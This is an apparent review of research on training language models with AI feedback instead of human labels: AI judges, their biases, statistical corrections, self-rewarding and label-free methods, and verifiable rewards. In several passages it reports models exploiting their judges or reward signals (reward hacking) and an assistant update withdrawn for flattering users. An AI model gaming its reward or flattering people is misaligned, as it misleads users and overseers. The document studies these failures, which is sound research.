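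Poor human labels might explain the RLHF model's lower harmless rate in this experiment, since Anthropic had crowdworkers pick the more harmful reply. Evasiveness can't explain it, because an evasive reply counts as harmless. Lee and colleagues also noticed that many responses were equally safe, and a forced choice between two such replies is close to random. The reward model trained on human labels was right about only 72.1% of held-out harmlessness comparisons, its lowest accuracy on the three tasks.

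An AI judge applies the same written instruction to every pair, and harmlessness may be easier to write into one than helpfulness. Advice on breaking into a neighbour's wifi is objectionable whoever asks, while the usefulness of an explanation of wifi depends on what the user already knows. This is a plausible reason for the 12-point gap, but nobody has tested it against the simpler explanation that the human labels were noisy.

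A harmless rate also doesn't measure helpfulness, since a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would score 100%. Bai and colleagues' crowdworker tests are more informative here because they measured both helpfulness and harmlessness.

AI judges do worse on questions that have a right answer. For *HRLAIF*, human evaluators checked 500 AI-labelled pairs in each main category of prompt and found that a basic AI judge was much less accurate on problem-solving than on open questions. The researchers then split the labelling of mathematics and multiple-choice problems into several stages, and overall accuracy rose by 9.75%.

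### A stronger judge, or a stronger author?

A strong model can also write the answers itself, and a developer could simply train on those. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, found that this worked at least as well as using the strong model as a judge. (The lead author is not the Sharma who led the sycophancy study.)

At the time, many open projects fine-tuned a base model on answers from GPT-3.5, then improved it with comparisons from the stronger GPT-4. The researchers reproduced this with several families of base models. They fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of their prompts. For the other nine-tenths, they paired the fine-tuned model's answer with GPT-3.5's, had GPT-4 pick the better one, and trained the model on these choices with DPO. For most base models, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval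 by more than 10 percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of DaVinci003.

Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts, without any comparisons, matched or beat this pipeline for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons, the comparisons added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude filled both roles. Sharma and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a stronger model to judge than to write the demonstrations.

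They explain this with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 possible answers. A typical answer from the teacher ranks around the 80th percentile, and one from the student around the 40th. Copying the teacher gives better answers on average than learning from 500,000 comparisons between pairs of the student's answers, even when the judge has perfect knowledge of quality, because the student rarely writes a very good answer for the judge to pick. Learning from the comparisons can work better if some of the student's answers are better than the teacher's.

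The choice of base model affected the win rate more than which model wrote the compared answers. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons after training on pairs that included its own answers, and 68.5% when Llama 7B's answers replaced them. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's.

The study's weakness is that no people graded the models. GPT-4 graded the models that had learned from GPT-4, and Claude graded those that had learned from Claude. If a judge rates writing higher when it resembles its own, the grades would favour the model that had imitated it. The set-up also favoured the AI-feedback models, which had trained on choices made by the same judge with the same prompt. Measuring the net effect would require human raters.

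The result has no bearing on how RLAIF compares with RLHF, because neither of the pipelines that Sharma and colleagues compared used new human labels. They also warn against concluding that demonstrations are enough when people write them. People find it easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones, and paid writers may produce worse answers than they would choose. For a language model, though, a comparison can cost more than a demonstration because the model has to read two full answers.

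Their criticism might explain part of the gain in the Google experiment, where a large model judged a small one's answers, because nobody there tried fine-tuning the small model on the large model's own summaries. But a stronger judge was not essential. When Lee and colleagues used a judge the same size as the model in training, people still preferred the result to the SFT model 68% of the time. Adjusting for length lowered this to 59%, the same adjusted figure as with the large judge.

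### Models that judge their own answers

In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues had the judge score answers directly during reinforcement learning, with no reward model. The judge rated an answer from 1 to 10, and the score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge assigns equal probability to 7 and 8, the score is 7.5. For helpful dialogue, the judge was an exact copy of the model at the start of training, yet people preferred the trained model to the starting one 66% of the time.

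A model can improve from its own judgments because it does not always write its best answer. If it can tell its better attempts from its worse ones, training can make the better ones more common. How much it can improve depends on how well it judges, and Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that language models are often better at writing answers than at comparing them.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, made the process repeatable. A model writes several answers to a prompt and scores them, the scores determine which pairs are used for DPO training, and the improved model repeats the process. They ran three rounds with Llama 2 70B and report that the model became better at both judging answers and following instructions. The model then outscored Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. Like the original AlpacaEval,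 this leaderboard uses a language model as the judge, so the result is weaker evidence of what people would prefer than human judgments would be.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), if the judge stops improving, its feedback stops helping and the model begins to exploit the judge's mistakes. In meta-rewarding, a proposed remedy, the same model writes answers, judges them, and evaluates its own judgments, and it is trained to judge better. This could catch careless judgments, but a mistaken belief that the model holds in all three roles would probably survive.

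*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) extends self-judging to the individual steps of mathematical reasoning. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves guarantees for a version in which the reward is the probability the model already assigns to its own answer. This reward is closer to the internal-coherence signals covered later than to a deliberate judgment.

### More recent comparisons

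Controlled comparisons of human and AI training labels still seem rare. *DeDPO* (2026) reports one for image generators. Training on 25% human labels and 75% synthetic ones did about as well as training on human labels alone, but only with a statistical correction for errors in the synthetic labels (covered in the next section). Ordinary DPO on the same mixture consistently did worse. In the part of the evaluation that used an AI judge, the judge preferred the corrected method's images to those of the fully human-labelled model about 57% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from an even split with only 200 prompts.

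*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares human and AI judgments of text from a model before and after reinforcement learning. A majority vote of four AI judges favoured the trained model on 63.3% of prompts and the original on 13.3%. A majority of human annotators favoured the trained model on 50.7% and the original on 8.7%. This left about 41% of prompts with no winner among the human annotators, compared with about 23% among the AI judges.

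Among prompts with a winner, people chose the trained model about 85% of the time and the AI judges about 83%. The two groups agreed closely on which model was better, but the AI judges were more likely to pick a winner. This matters more in training than in evaluation, because the assistant can learn to pursue differences that people consider negligible. The test was small and its annotators were not experts.

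### Biases of AI judges

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that an AI judge prefers one response over another and the probability that people do. As with human raters, consistent biases matter most, because collecting more labels doesn't average them out.

Lee and colleagues tested their AI judges for position bias by showing them each pair of summaries in both orders. The largest PaLM 2 judge contradicted itself on 18% of pairs by choosing the same position both times. The medium-sized judge did so on 21% and the smallest on 56%. In these cases, the largest judge nearly always favoured the summary it saw first, while the smaller two favoured the second.

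Averaging the judge's preferences across the two orders removes most of the harm. If a judge gives 90% to whichever summary comes first, each summary averages 50%, so the label carries no information instead of favoring the wrong summary. But many labels become nearly useless, which may be one reason the smallest judge agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the largest.

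AI judges and people both tend to prefer longer answers. In the same experiment, summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 164 (24% longer) after training on AI labels and 161 (22% longer) after training on human ones. Much of the apparent improvement in quality came from length, since adjusting for it cut the RLAIF model's win rate over SFT from 71% to 59%.

Developers can subtract a length penalty from the reward, as the open post-training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) does. They can also add a warning to the judge's prompt. The prompt in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) instructs the judge to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants. Developers still have to test whether the judge follows such instructions.

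An AI judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure, because those answers may actually be better. A researcher needs human verdicts on the same pairs to check whether the judge picks its own answers more often than people do. None of the training experiments above isolated this effect. Using a judge from a different model family should reduce it, but hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers leaves their style visible. Self-rewarding methods can't avoid the problem, since the model always judges its own writing.

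Human annotators share some of the faults of AI judges. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared two ways of collecting feedback, scoring each response separately and choosing the better of two. The scores disagreed with the direct choices in 60% of comparisons, for human and AI annotators alike. Developers who replace people with a model therefore still have to decide whether to ask for scores or choices.

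### The human feedback inside the judge

An RLAIF project's label count omits the human labels used to train its judge. The judges in Sharma and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and Claude, came from companies that had already collected human comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) gives a clearer case. Its judge was a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat model, which Meta had already trained on human comparisons. The judge first wrote its own answer, then used it as a reference for criticising others. The paper reports good labels from instructions as brief as "best for humanity", but the judge did not have to work out from those three words what people like in an answer.

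Other projects reuse old feedback more directly. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), a weaker model learns from labelled comparisons and then labels a much larger set. *Rufus-Air* has a stage called RLHF that uses no new human labels. An existing open reward model supplies every score, and the prompts come from Anthropic's 2022 dataset.

*RightDiff* (2026) trained a judge on public comparisons, some of which people had verified. A larger model wrote out the reasoning for each verdict, and *RightDiff* discarded the reasoning whenever the verdict contradicted the existing label.

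Reusing labels is sensible, since one set can serve many developers at almost no extra cost, but it also preserves the labels' faults. If the people who made the original comparisons rewarded flattery, a judge trained on those comparisons can reward it in millions of new ones. An old judge may also miss problems that appear only in newer models' answers.

Two of the experiments used judges trained on less human feedback. The PaLM 2 judges had been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning, so RLAIF's tie with RLHF is more impressive than it would be with GPT-4 as the judge. However, Lee and colleagues chose the judge's prompt for each task by testing several versions against 3,000 to 4,000 human comparisons, so human labels still shaped the judge's instructions.

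The basic version of Constitutional AI went further and used a pretrained model as the judge for harmlessness. Before training any assistants, Bai and colleagues had tested such models on 438 pairs of responses. The pretrained models performed nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, especially when the pretrained models reasoned before judging. The step-by-step variant instead used the assistant trained on human helpfulness comparisons as the judge, and it produced a model that was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the basic version's.

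This small difference suggests that a judge of harmlessness may not need to be trained on human comparisons. The evidence is limited because the two versions also differed in whether the judge reasoned, how its prompt was laid out and how the team limited its labels. Both versions also started from answers that the helpful RLHF assistant had revised, and both used human labels for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues expected that models could eventually be trained to be helpful without human feedback too, but left this to future work.

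### Measuring what the judge inherits

A cleaner experiment would build several judges from the same base model. One would get only a prompt, another would also learn from demonstrations, and the rest would learn from those demonstrations plus 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 human comparisons. Every judge would use the same principles to label the same pairs of responses, with each pair shown in both orders. The responses would come from a model never trained on human comparisons, and the researchers would write the judges' prompts without checking them against human labels.

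The researchers would then train identical copies of one starting model, each on a different judge's labels, and one more copy on human labels for the same pairs. People who hadn't made any of the labels would compare the resulting assistants on both familiar requests and situations absent from the training data, with enough time to check facts. If the assistant trained on the prompt-only judge's labels did as well as the others, the old comparisons would be unnecessary for that task. If not, the results would show how many comparisons a judge needs before its labels can replace people's.

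The choice of base model would matter a great deal. Web text collected since 2023 contains many conversations with assistants trained with RLHF, so a recent base model may have absorbed human preferences without any post-training. To rule this out, the researchers would have to pretrain a model on older text, which would be expensive and would probably produce a weaker judge.

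## How many human labels does it take to correct an AI judge?

An AI judge can label a million pairs of responses cheaply, but if it favours long answers, all million labels will have that bias. Human labels cost too much to collect on that scale, but a few thousand of them can show how far the judge's preferences differ from people's. When the goal is to measure a win rate, combining the two kinds of label rarely gives a more precise estimate than doubling the number of human labels would. In training, several teams have come close to the results of full labelling, or beaten them, with 30% of the labels or fewer. However, those experiments often used simulated errors or language models in place of real judges and people.

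### Why more AI labels don't help

Collecting more labels from an AI judge doesn't remove its consistent errors, just as collecting more human labels doesn't remove errors the raters share. Suppose people prefer a new assistant to an old one in exactly half of comparisons, but an AI judge picks the new one 55% of the time because its answers are longer. A million AI labels will still give a win rate of 55%.

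Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that an AI judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can still misstate an assistant's score by up to 15 points in either direction, if its mistakes all favour the same side. It could overrate one assistant by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so its ranking of the two is guaranteed to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points, and leading models often differ by just a few.

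A judge can even reverse a ranking. For example, this would happen if it marked answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, and the assistants were right whenever the judge was right and sometimes when it was wrong. Each additional correct answer would then contradict the judge, so the best assistant would get the lowest mark. Dorner and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which Llama-3 70B marked ten leading models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama-3 answered 79% of the questions correctly, but its ranking of the models differed greatly from the true one.

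### Correcting an average

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the same pairs, measure how far the judge is off on that sample, and adjust its overall average:

corrected win rate = judge's average on the large set + (people's average − judge's average) on the small set

If the judge reports 55% on both sets but people report 50% on the small one, the judge is 5 points too high there, so the corrected figure for the large set is 50%. This estimate is right on average, no matter how biased the judge is. The remaining error is random and comes mostly from the small number of human labels.

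The size of that error depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and people's, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if the judge's labels carry no information about people's. With n human labels, N additional AI labels and the best weighting of the judge's contribution, the error variance is

(variance with the human labels alone) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

As the number of AI labels, N, grows, the multiplier approaches 1 − ρ². At a correlation of ρ = 0.7, this limit is 0.51, so 1,000 human labels with unlimited AI labels give the same precision as about 1,960 human labels alone (1,000/0.51). With 1,000 human labels, 10,000 AI labels are enough to match the precision of about 1,800. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 human labels alone, or about 1,225 with unlimited AI labels at this correlation.

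If wins and losses are equally common and the judge errs equally often in both directions, the correlation ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. A ρ of 0.7 then means 85% agreement, the rate Dorner and colleagues give for AI judges and experts on MT-Bench. The largest judge in Google's comparison of RLAIF with RLHF agreed with people on 78% of pairs. That makes ρ 0.56, so 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's labels would give only as much precision as about 1,460 human labels alone.

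People's inconsistency also limits how many labels a judge can save, because no judge can predict the random part of a person's choice. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If two contractors' choices on a pair are independent draws with the same probabilities, then even a judge that knew those probabilities would have a ρ² of only 2 × 0.726 − 1, or about 0.45, with a single contractor's labels. With that judge, 1,000 labels would be as informative as about 1,820 labels without one, at most.

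### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than this correction if it uses only the two sets of labels and doesn't model how they depend on the prompt. They also show that if the judge's marks are right at least half the time, but no more often than the assistant succeeds, ρ² is at most one half. AI labels can then at best double the value of the human ones. On yes-or-no questions, the condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the assistant it is marking, which is common when an older model judges a new one.

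The limit applies even when a judge agrees with people most of the time. If an assistant answers safely 95% of the time, a judge that calls every answer safe will agree with people 95% of the time but identify none of the unsafe answers.

The condition can fail in important cases, such as when judging is much easier than doing the task. It also fails for most usable judges in an even contest between two assistants, because the success rate is then 50% and these judges agree with people more often than that. The saving in such a contest can exceed a factor of two, but with balanced errors this requires the judge to agree with individual human labels more than about 85% of the time. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues saw savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

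Developers who correct a known bias directly, for instance by adjusting every verdict for length, still need human labels to tell whether the correction helps. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), adjusting for length helped to identify the best answers on a benchmark where length was irrelevant to quality. On a collection of machine-written summaries, the adjustment made the results worse because people also gave longer summaries higher scores.

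### Correcting the labels used for training

The factor-of-two limit applies to a single number for a fixed assistant. Training requires reliable preferences across many kinds of response. It also changes the assistant, so a correction based on the assistant's answers before training may not fit its later answers.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* adapts the correction for averages to DPO. The method computes the DPO loss on the large AI-labelled set. On the smaller set, where each pair has both kinds of label, it computes the loss with the AI labels and again with the human labels, then subtracts the difference from the loss on the large set. If a different model wrote the responses in the smaller set, the method gives more weight to pairs that resemble those in the large set. *DeDPO*, the image-generation experiment with 25% human labels, used a similar correction.

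The method comes with a guarantee, which assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the model being trained can represent the best policy. The human-labelled pairs must also cover the kinds of response in the AI-labelled set. Under these conditions, the gap between the trained model and the best possible one shrinks roughly as

√(1/N) + √(ν/n)

where ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. A third term covers errors in the reweighting. If ν falls by half, half as many human labels keep the second term the same size. The formula leaves out constants that nobody knows, so it can't tell a developer how many labels to buy.

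In the main experiments, the team randomly flipped 40% of the labels in existing comparisons to imitate an AI judge, then restored the correct label for 20% of the pairs. In the last row of the table, a small Qwen model supplied the AI labels and a larger one stood in for the human labellers. The figures are win rates in percent, against the starting model for sentiment and against reference answers for the rest.

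| Task | Source of the errors | Ordinary DPO on the mixture | Corrected DPO | DPO with every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Random flips | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | Random flips | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue | A weaker model's judgments | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

Random flips are much easier to correct than a real bias, because they shrink a majority without reversing it. If 80% of people prefer response A, flipping 40% of their labels still leaves A with 56%. The two dialogue experiments are consistent with this. The Qwen models disagreed on 38% of pairs, close to the 40% flip rate. But the correction closed only about 60% of the gap between ordinary DPO and full labelling for the Qwen labels, compared with 92% for random flips.

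The experiments also don't compare against DPO trained on the 20% of correct labels alone. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much the AI labels contributed. The correction might have worked mainly by keeping bad labels from outweighing good ones.

A second method in the same paper drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and has the assistant write new responses during training. It has stronger theoretical guarantees but performed worse in practice. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, or to 77.6% with extra weight on the human-labelled data. Training with every label correct reached 85.3%.

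### Sending only the hard cases to people

All of these corrections use human labels to learn about the judge's errors in general. Another approach, usually called routing, has the judge label the pairs that are easy for it and people label the rest. This is similar to choosing informative comparisons during training, but it also involves choosing who labels each one. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose a comparison and an annotator together, based on how reliable each annotator is. An AI judge could be one of the annotators.

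People can correct more of an AI judge's errors by relabeling its low-confidence pairs than by relabeling the same number at random. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs, 2,000 of them with low confidence. Its labels differ from people's on 40% of the low-confidence pairs and 10% of the others, which makes 800 errors in each group. Relabeling the low-confidence pairs would remove 800 errors, while relabeling 2,000 random pairs would remove only about 320.

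The judge was confident when it made the 800 remaining errors, and no person has checked them. If most come from a preference for longer answers, the training data will still contain that bias. The developer can't detect it from the human labels, because they cover only the pairs the judge was unsure about. Applying the 40% disagreement rate from those labels to the other 8,000 pairs would overestimate the errors there by a factor of four.

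Some of the human labels therefore have to go to a random sample of the easy cases. A standard rule in survey sampling gives the most precise estimate of the judge's overall bias by allocating labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the errors within it. In this example, about two-thirds of the labels would go to pairs the judge was confident about, which is nearly the opposite of how they would be allocated to correct individual labels.

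*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true and false positive rates in its estimate. It can use different rates for different kinds of output, in case the judge is more reliable on some than others.

### Trusting the labels a model is sure about

A developer can also use a model's confidence to add training labels without asking people for more. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on a small share of a dataset's labels and had it label the rest. They kept the labels it gave a probability of at least 80%, retrained the model on those and the original ones, and repeated the process. With one-sixteenth of the labels, about 44,000, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 68.8% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better response. After three rounds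 of self-labelling it scored 84.2%, close to the 86.2% it reached with all the labels.

The fraction of labels a developer can save depends on the model. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model started with a quarter of the labels, about 175,000, and its score rose from 52.4% to 62.5%, compared with 65.8% for full labelling. Some of the original labels came from AI rather than humans, because the dataset included UltraFeedback. He and colleagues tested the reward models but did not use them to train an assistant.

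Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, did train assistants. They fitted a small model to 30% of the human comparisons in a dataset and had it label the other 70%. They then trained a larger model on the new labels, with each pair counting in proportion to

weight = 2 × (P − ½)

where P is the small model's probability that its chosen response is the better one. A label with a P of 55% gets a weight of 0.1, and one with a P of 95% gets 0.9.

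This approach beat ordinary DPO trained on all the human labels in seven of eight comparisons, by 1 to 12.3 percentage points, and lost the other by 2 points. With 20% of the human labels, it scored 70.3%, against 69.7% for full labelling. In the Anthropic dataset used there, 20% is still about 34,000 labels.

The small models' labels worked better, which is surprising because the models matched the human labels on only 63% to 69% of the pairs they had not trained on. One plausible reason is that many human labels on close pairs are nearly random, and the weights make those pairs count for less. Ordinary DPO gave every human label equal weight, so some of the gain may have come from the weighting alone, and weighting might have helped the human labels as much.

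The scores are also weak evidence that people would prefer the trained assistants' answers. Each score is the share of prompts on which a reward model rated the trained assistant's answer above its starting model's. Afzali and colleagues fine-tuned each method's starting model on the responses that its labels marked as better, so the two methods began from different models, and a worse starting model is easier to beat. They also ran each experiment only once, so the 0.6-point lead at 20% is too small to mean much.

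Confidence weighting reduces the influence of near-random labels. But the small model can also be confident in labels that reflect a bias it learned from people, such as a preference for flattery, and those labels will get nearly full weight.

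## Which other cheap signals work, and where do they fail?

Developers can also train models on labels generated by a base model, results from programs that check answers, lists of grading criteria, and ratings from users. Self-generated labels have matched human ones on several benchmarks, and automatic checks have brought large gains in mathematics. All of these signals become unreliable when what they reward differs from what the developer wants. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update because it flattered people. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings.

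### Labels that fit together

A base model is trained on a great deal of text about truth, mathematics and helpfulness, so it may already be able to recognise a good answer if it applies the right idea. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to use this ability without human labels. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels that the model can most easily predict from one another.

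Take a list of proposed solutions to mathematics problems, each labelled true or false. Hide one label, show the model all the other solutions with their labels, and see how probable it finds the hidden one. If the labels follow an idea that the model understands, such as correctness, it can predict the hidden label with confidence. If they are random, it can't. Wen and colleagues repeat this for every example and add up the results to get the mutual predictability of a labelled dataset D:

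P(D) = sum of log p(label | its example, all the other labelled examples)

Calling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the algorithm counts contradictions too. Two solutions to one problem can't both be true if their final answers differ, and response A can't be both better and worse than response B. With I(D) as the number of contradictions, the overall score is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

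The team normally started with α at 50. At that setting, raising the probability of one label from 60% to 90% adds about 20 points to the score, while a contradictory pair subtracts only one or two. This probably explains why maximising the score still left many contradictions, and why the algorithm has a separate step to remove them.

The algorithm can't try every possible set of labels, since 2,000 true-or-false labels have about 10^602 combinations. It starts with a few examples, typically eight, labelled at random. It then picks another example, gives it the label that the model rates most probable, and resolves any contradictions in whichever way scores best. It keeps the change if the total score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, which helps it escape from a bad start. With the team's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept at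 the beginning and about a 1% chance after 2,000 steps. The algorithm can also correct earlier labels.

The table shows how accurately Llama 3.1 models classified new examples after learning from different labels. The models in the third column learned from the benchmark's correct labels, except on Alpaca, where they learned from crowdworkers' labels.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels |
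|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

On Alpaca, ICM outperformed labels from a single crowdworker per pair, while the test used the majority view of four people. Wen and colleagues included the blog-post task because models are much better at it than people. Their five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time.

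Coherence seems to matter separately from accuracy. When the team randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was only as accurate as ICM's, models learned less from them than from ICM's. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) found the same with opinion surveys in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. They used ICM to guess how people in a given country or political party would answer, then put those guesses in a model's prompt as examples. The model predicted national opinions on new questions with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from real survey data. Equally accurate but less coherent examples lowered accuracy by about eight points.

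These averages hide failures for some groups. The examples did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria, Russia or American political independents, and predictions for Brazil got worse. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that the base model was trained on too little text about some populations. For these groups, they found that human labels on the questions where the model was least certain helped much more than the same number of labels on arbitrary questions.

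### An assistant trained on its own labels

In the first version of their paper, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 6,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's production data. They trained a reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 pairs, and trained a final reward model on the full set. The final model picked the better response 75.0% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on human labels. An assistant trained from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model with the ICM-based reward model won 60% of its comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model.

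A revised version describes an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, trained using 5,000 unlabelled pairs. On average it matched its counterpart trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

Wen and colleagues used a production reward model for scoring but do not say what data it was trained on. They describe the human labels in Anthropic's production data as high-quality, so the reward model was probably trained on human comparisons too. If so, the result shows that label-free training can produce an assistant that scores well on a model of human preferences. It doesn't show how people would rate the assistant, or how the assistant would behave in situations where the reward model's scores are wrong.

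In the revised paper, a Haiku reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with ICM's labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 15.2%, and for Sonnet the lead was 6%. Against reward models trained on 5,000 human labels, ICM stayed slightly ahead with Haiku, but human labels did better on average with Sonnet. On two difficult parts of RewardBench where most of the reward models scored close to chance, the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time.

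Sonnet did not need human labels less than Haiku did, which is some evidence against the idea that stronger base models make them unnecessary, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to outperform human labels on tasks where models become far better than people. They also say that people would have to write the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

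### When the model picks the wrong idea

ICM can only find an idea that already stands out to the model. Wen and colleagues tested this by inventing a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then telling the model only to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance. One sentence of instruction would have described the preference completely, so the problem wasn't really a shortage of labels. A developer with unusual requirements still has to communicate them somehow, because ICM can't find them through coherence alone.

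In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later questioned how demanding the original benchmarks were. Just putting a few randomly labelled examples in a base model's prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones, presumably because the examples showed the model what kind of task it faced. Feeding the model's predictions back in as new examples and removing contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap, without ICM's computationally intensive search.

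Correct labels regained their advantage with more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around 10 percentage points. Their label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near chance. They did not test ICM at that size. They suggest that in larger training runs a model learns something new that it cannot get from its own labels.

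They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA test. Its consistency rule forced answers that were all false to share a label, so a model that recognised one obvious falsehood could label the others correctly without judging them. Wen and colleagues report that removing the rule made their TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, so the leak doesn't explain most of ICM's success there.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on Alpaca with the official code, even though the original team confirmed the settings. The labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to 46% before the algorithm had finished 256 examples. Without correct labels to measure accuracy against, a developer would not have known when to stop.

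Some of the same researchers designed harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). They used the cheaper feedback method in place of ICM, along with several methods that look for a "truth" signal in a model's internal activations. When they added a note that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

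Imbalanced data also caused problems. The researchers tested how well each method distinguished malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe, as real examples often would be. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no label-free method scored above 0.75. A method trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model, so labels from a trivially easy task were more useful than no labels in this test.

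The political result is more worrying for anyone who wants to replace human feedback. A coherent set of labels can reflect flattery or partisanship as easily as truth. The developer gets no warning when this happens, because these methods are most attractive where nobody has correct labels to compare with.

### Checking the answer automatically

Human comparisons became popular in language-model training because good behaviour is hard to define in a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that games have a built-in reward, while a hand-written rule for good conversation would miss most of what makes it good and encourage the system to exploit the rule. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards goes back to hand-written rules for tasks where they work. A program checks whether a final answer matches a known solution or whether code passes its tests. This check replaces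 both the human comparisons and the reward model, though someone still has to supply the solutions or tests.

DeepSeek used this method for R1-Zero, the forerunner of its reasoning model R1. It started from a base model and used no demonstrations. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the program rewarded the correct ones, with a further reward for using the required layout. Leaving layout aside, suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The training signal for each answer is

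(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek said that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training. But for the finished R1, the company went back to preference-based reward models to make the assistant helpful and harmless in general conversation, where it had no answer key.

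Even in mathematics, checking the final answer doesn't test the reasoning behind it. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that a solution with two errors that cancel out earns full reward, and training then reinforces the faulty reasoning. Grading every step would avoid this, but experts usually have to label the steps.

Gadetsky and colleagues replaced the experts with a language model's own probabilities, an approach similar to ICM's. They marked each step of a solution with a plus or a minus and measured the probability the model assigned to those marks. Suppose the model assigns a plus to the first three steps with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 20%. The probability that the first mistake comes in step three is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%, compared with 14% for no mistake in those steps. Judging several solutions together made the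 estimates more reliable, because each solution served as an example for the next. They then trained a separate model to find the first mistake in new solutions.

This label-free model located the first mistake in a solution up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model judging each solution alone. Using it as the reward in training raised a small Qwen mathematics model's accuracy by 4% compared with training on final answers. The small model sometimes exploited this reward, but less often than it exploited a version trained on correct step labels. The method needs no step labels, but it uses a language model that had already been post-trained, possibly with human feedback.

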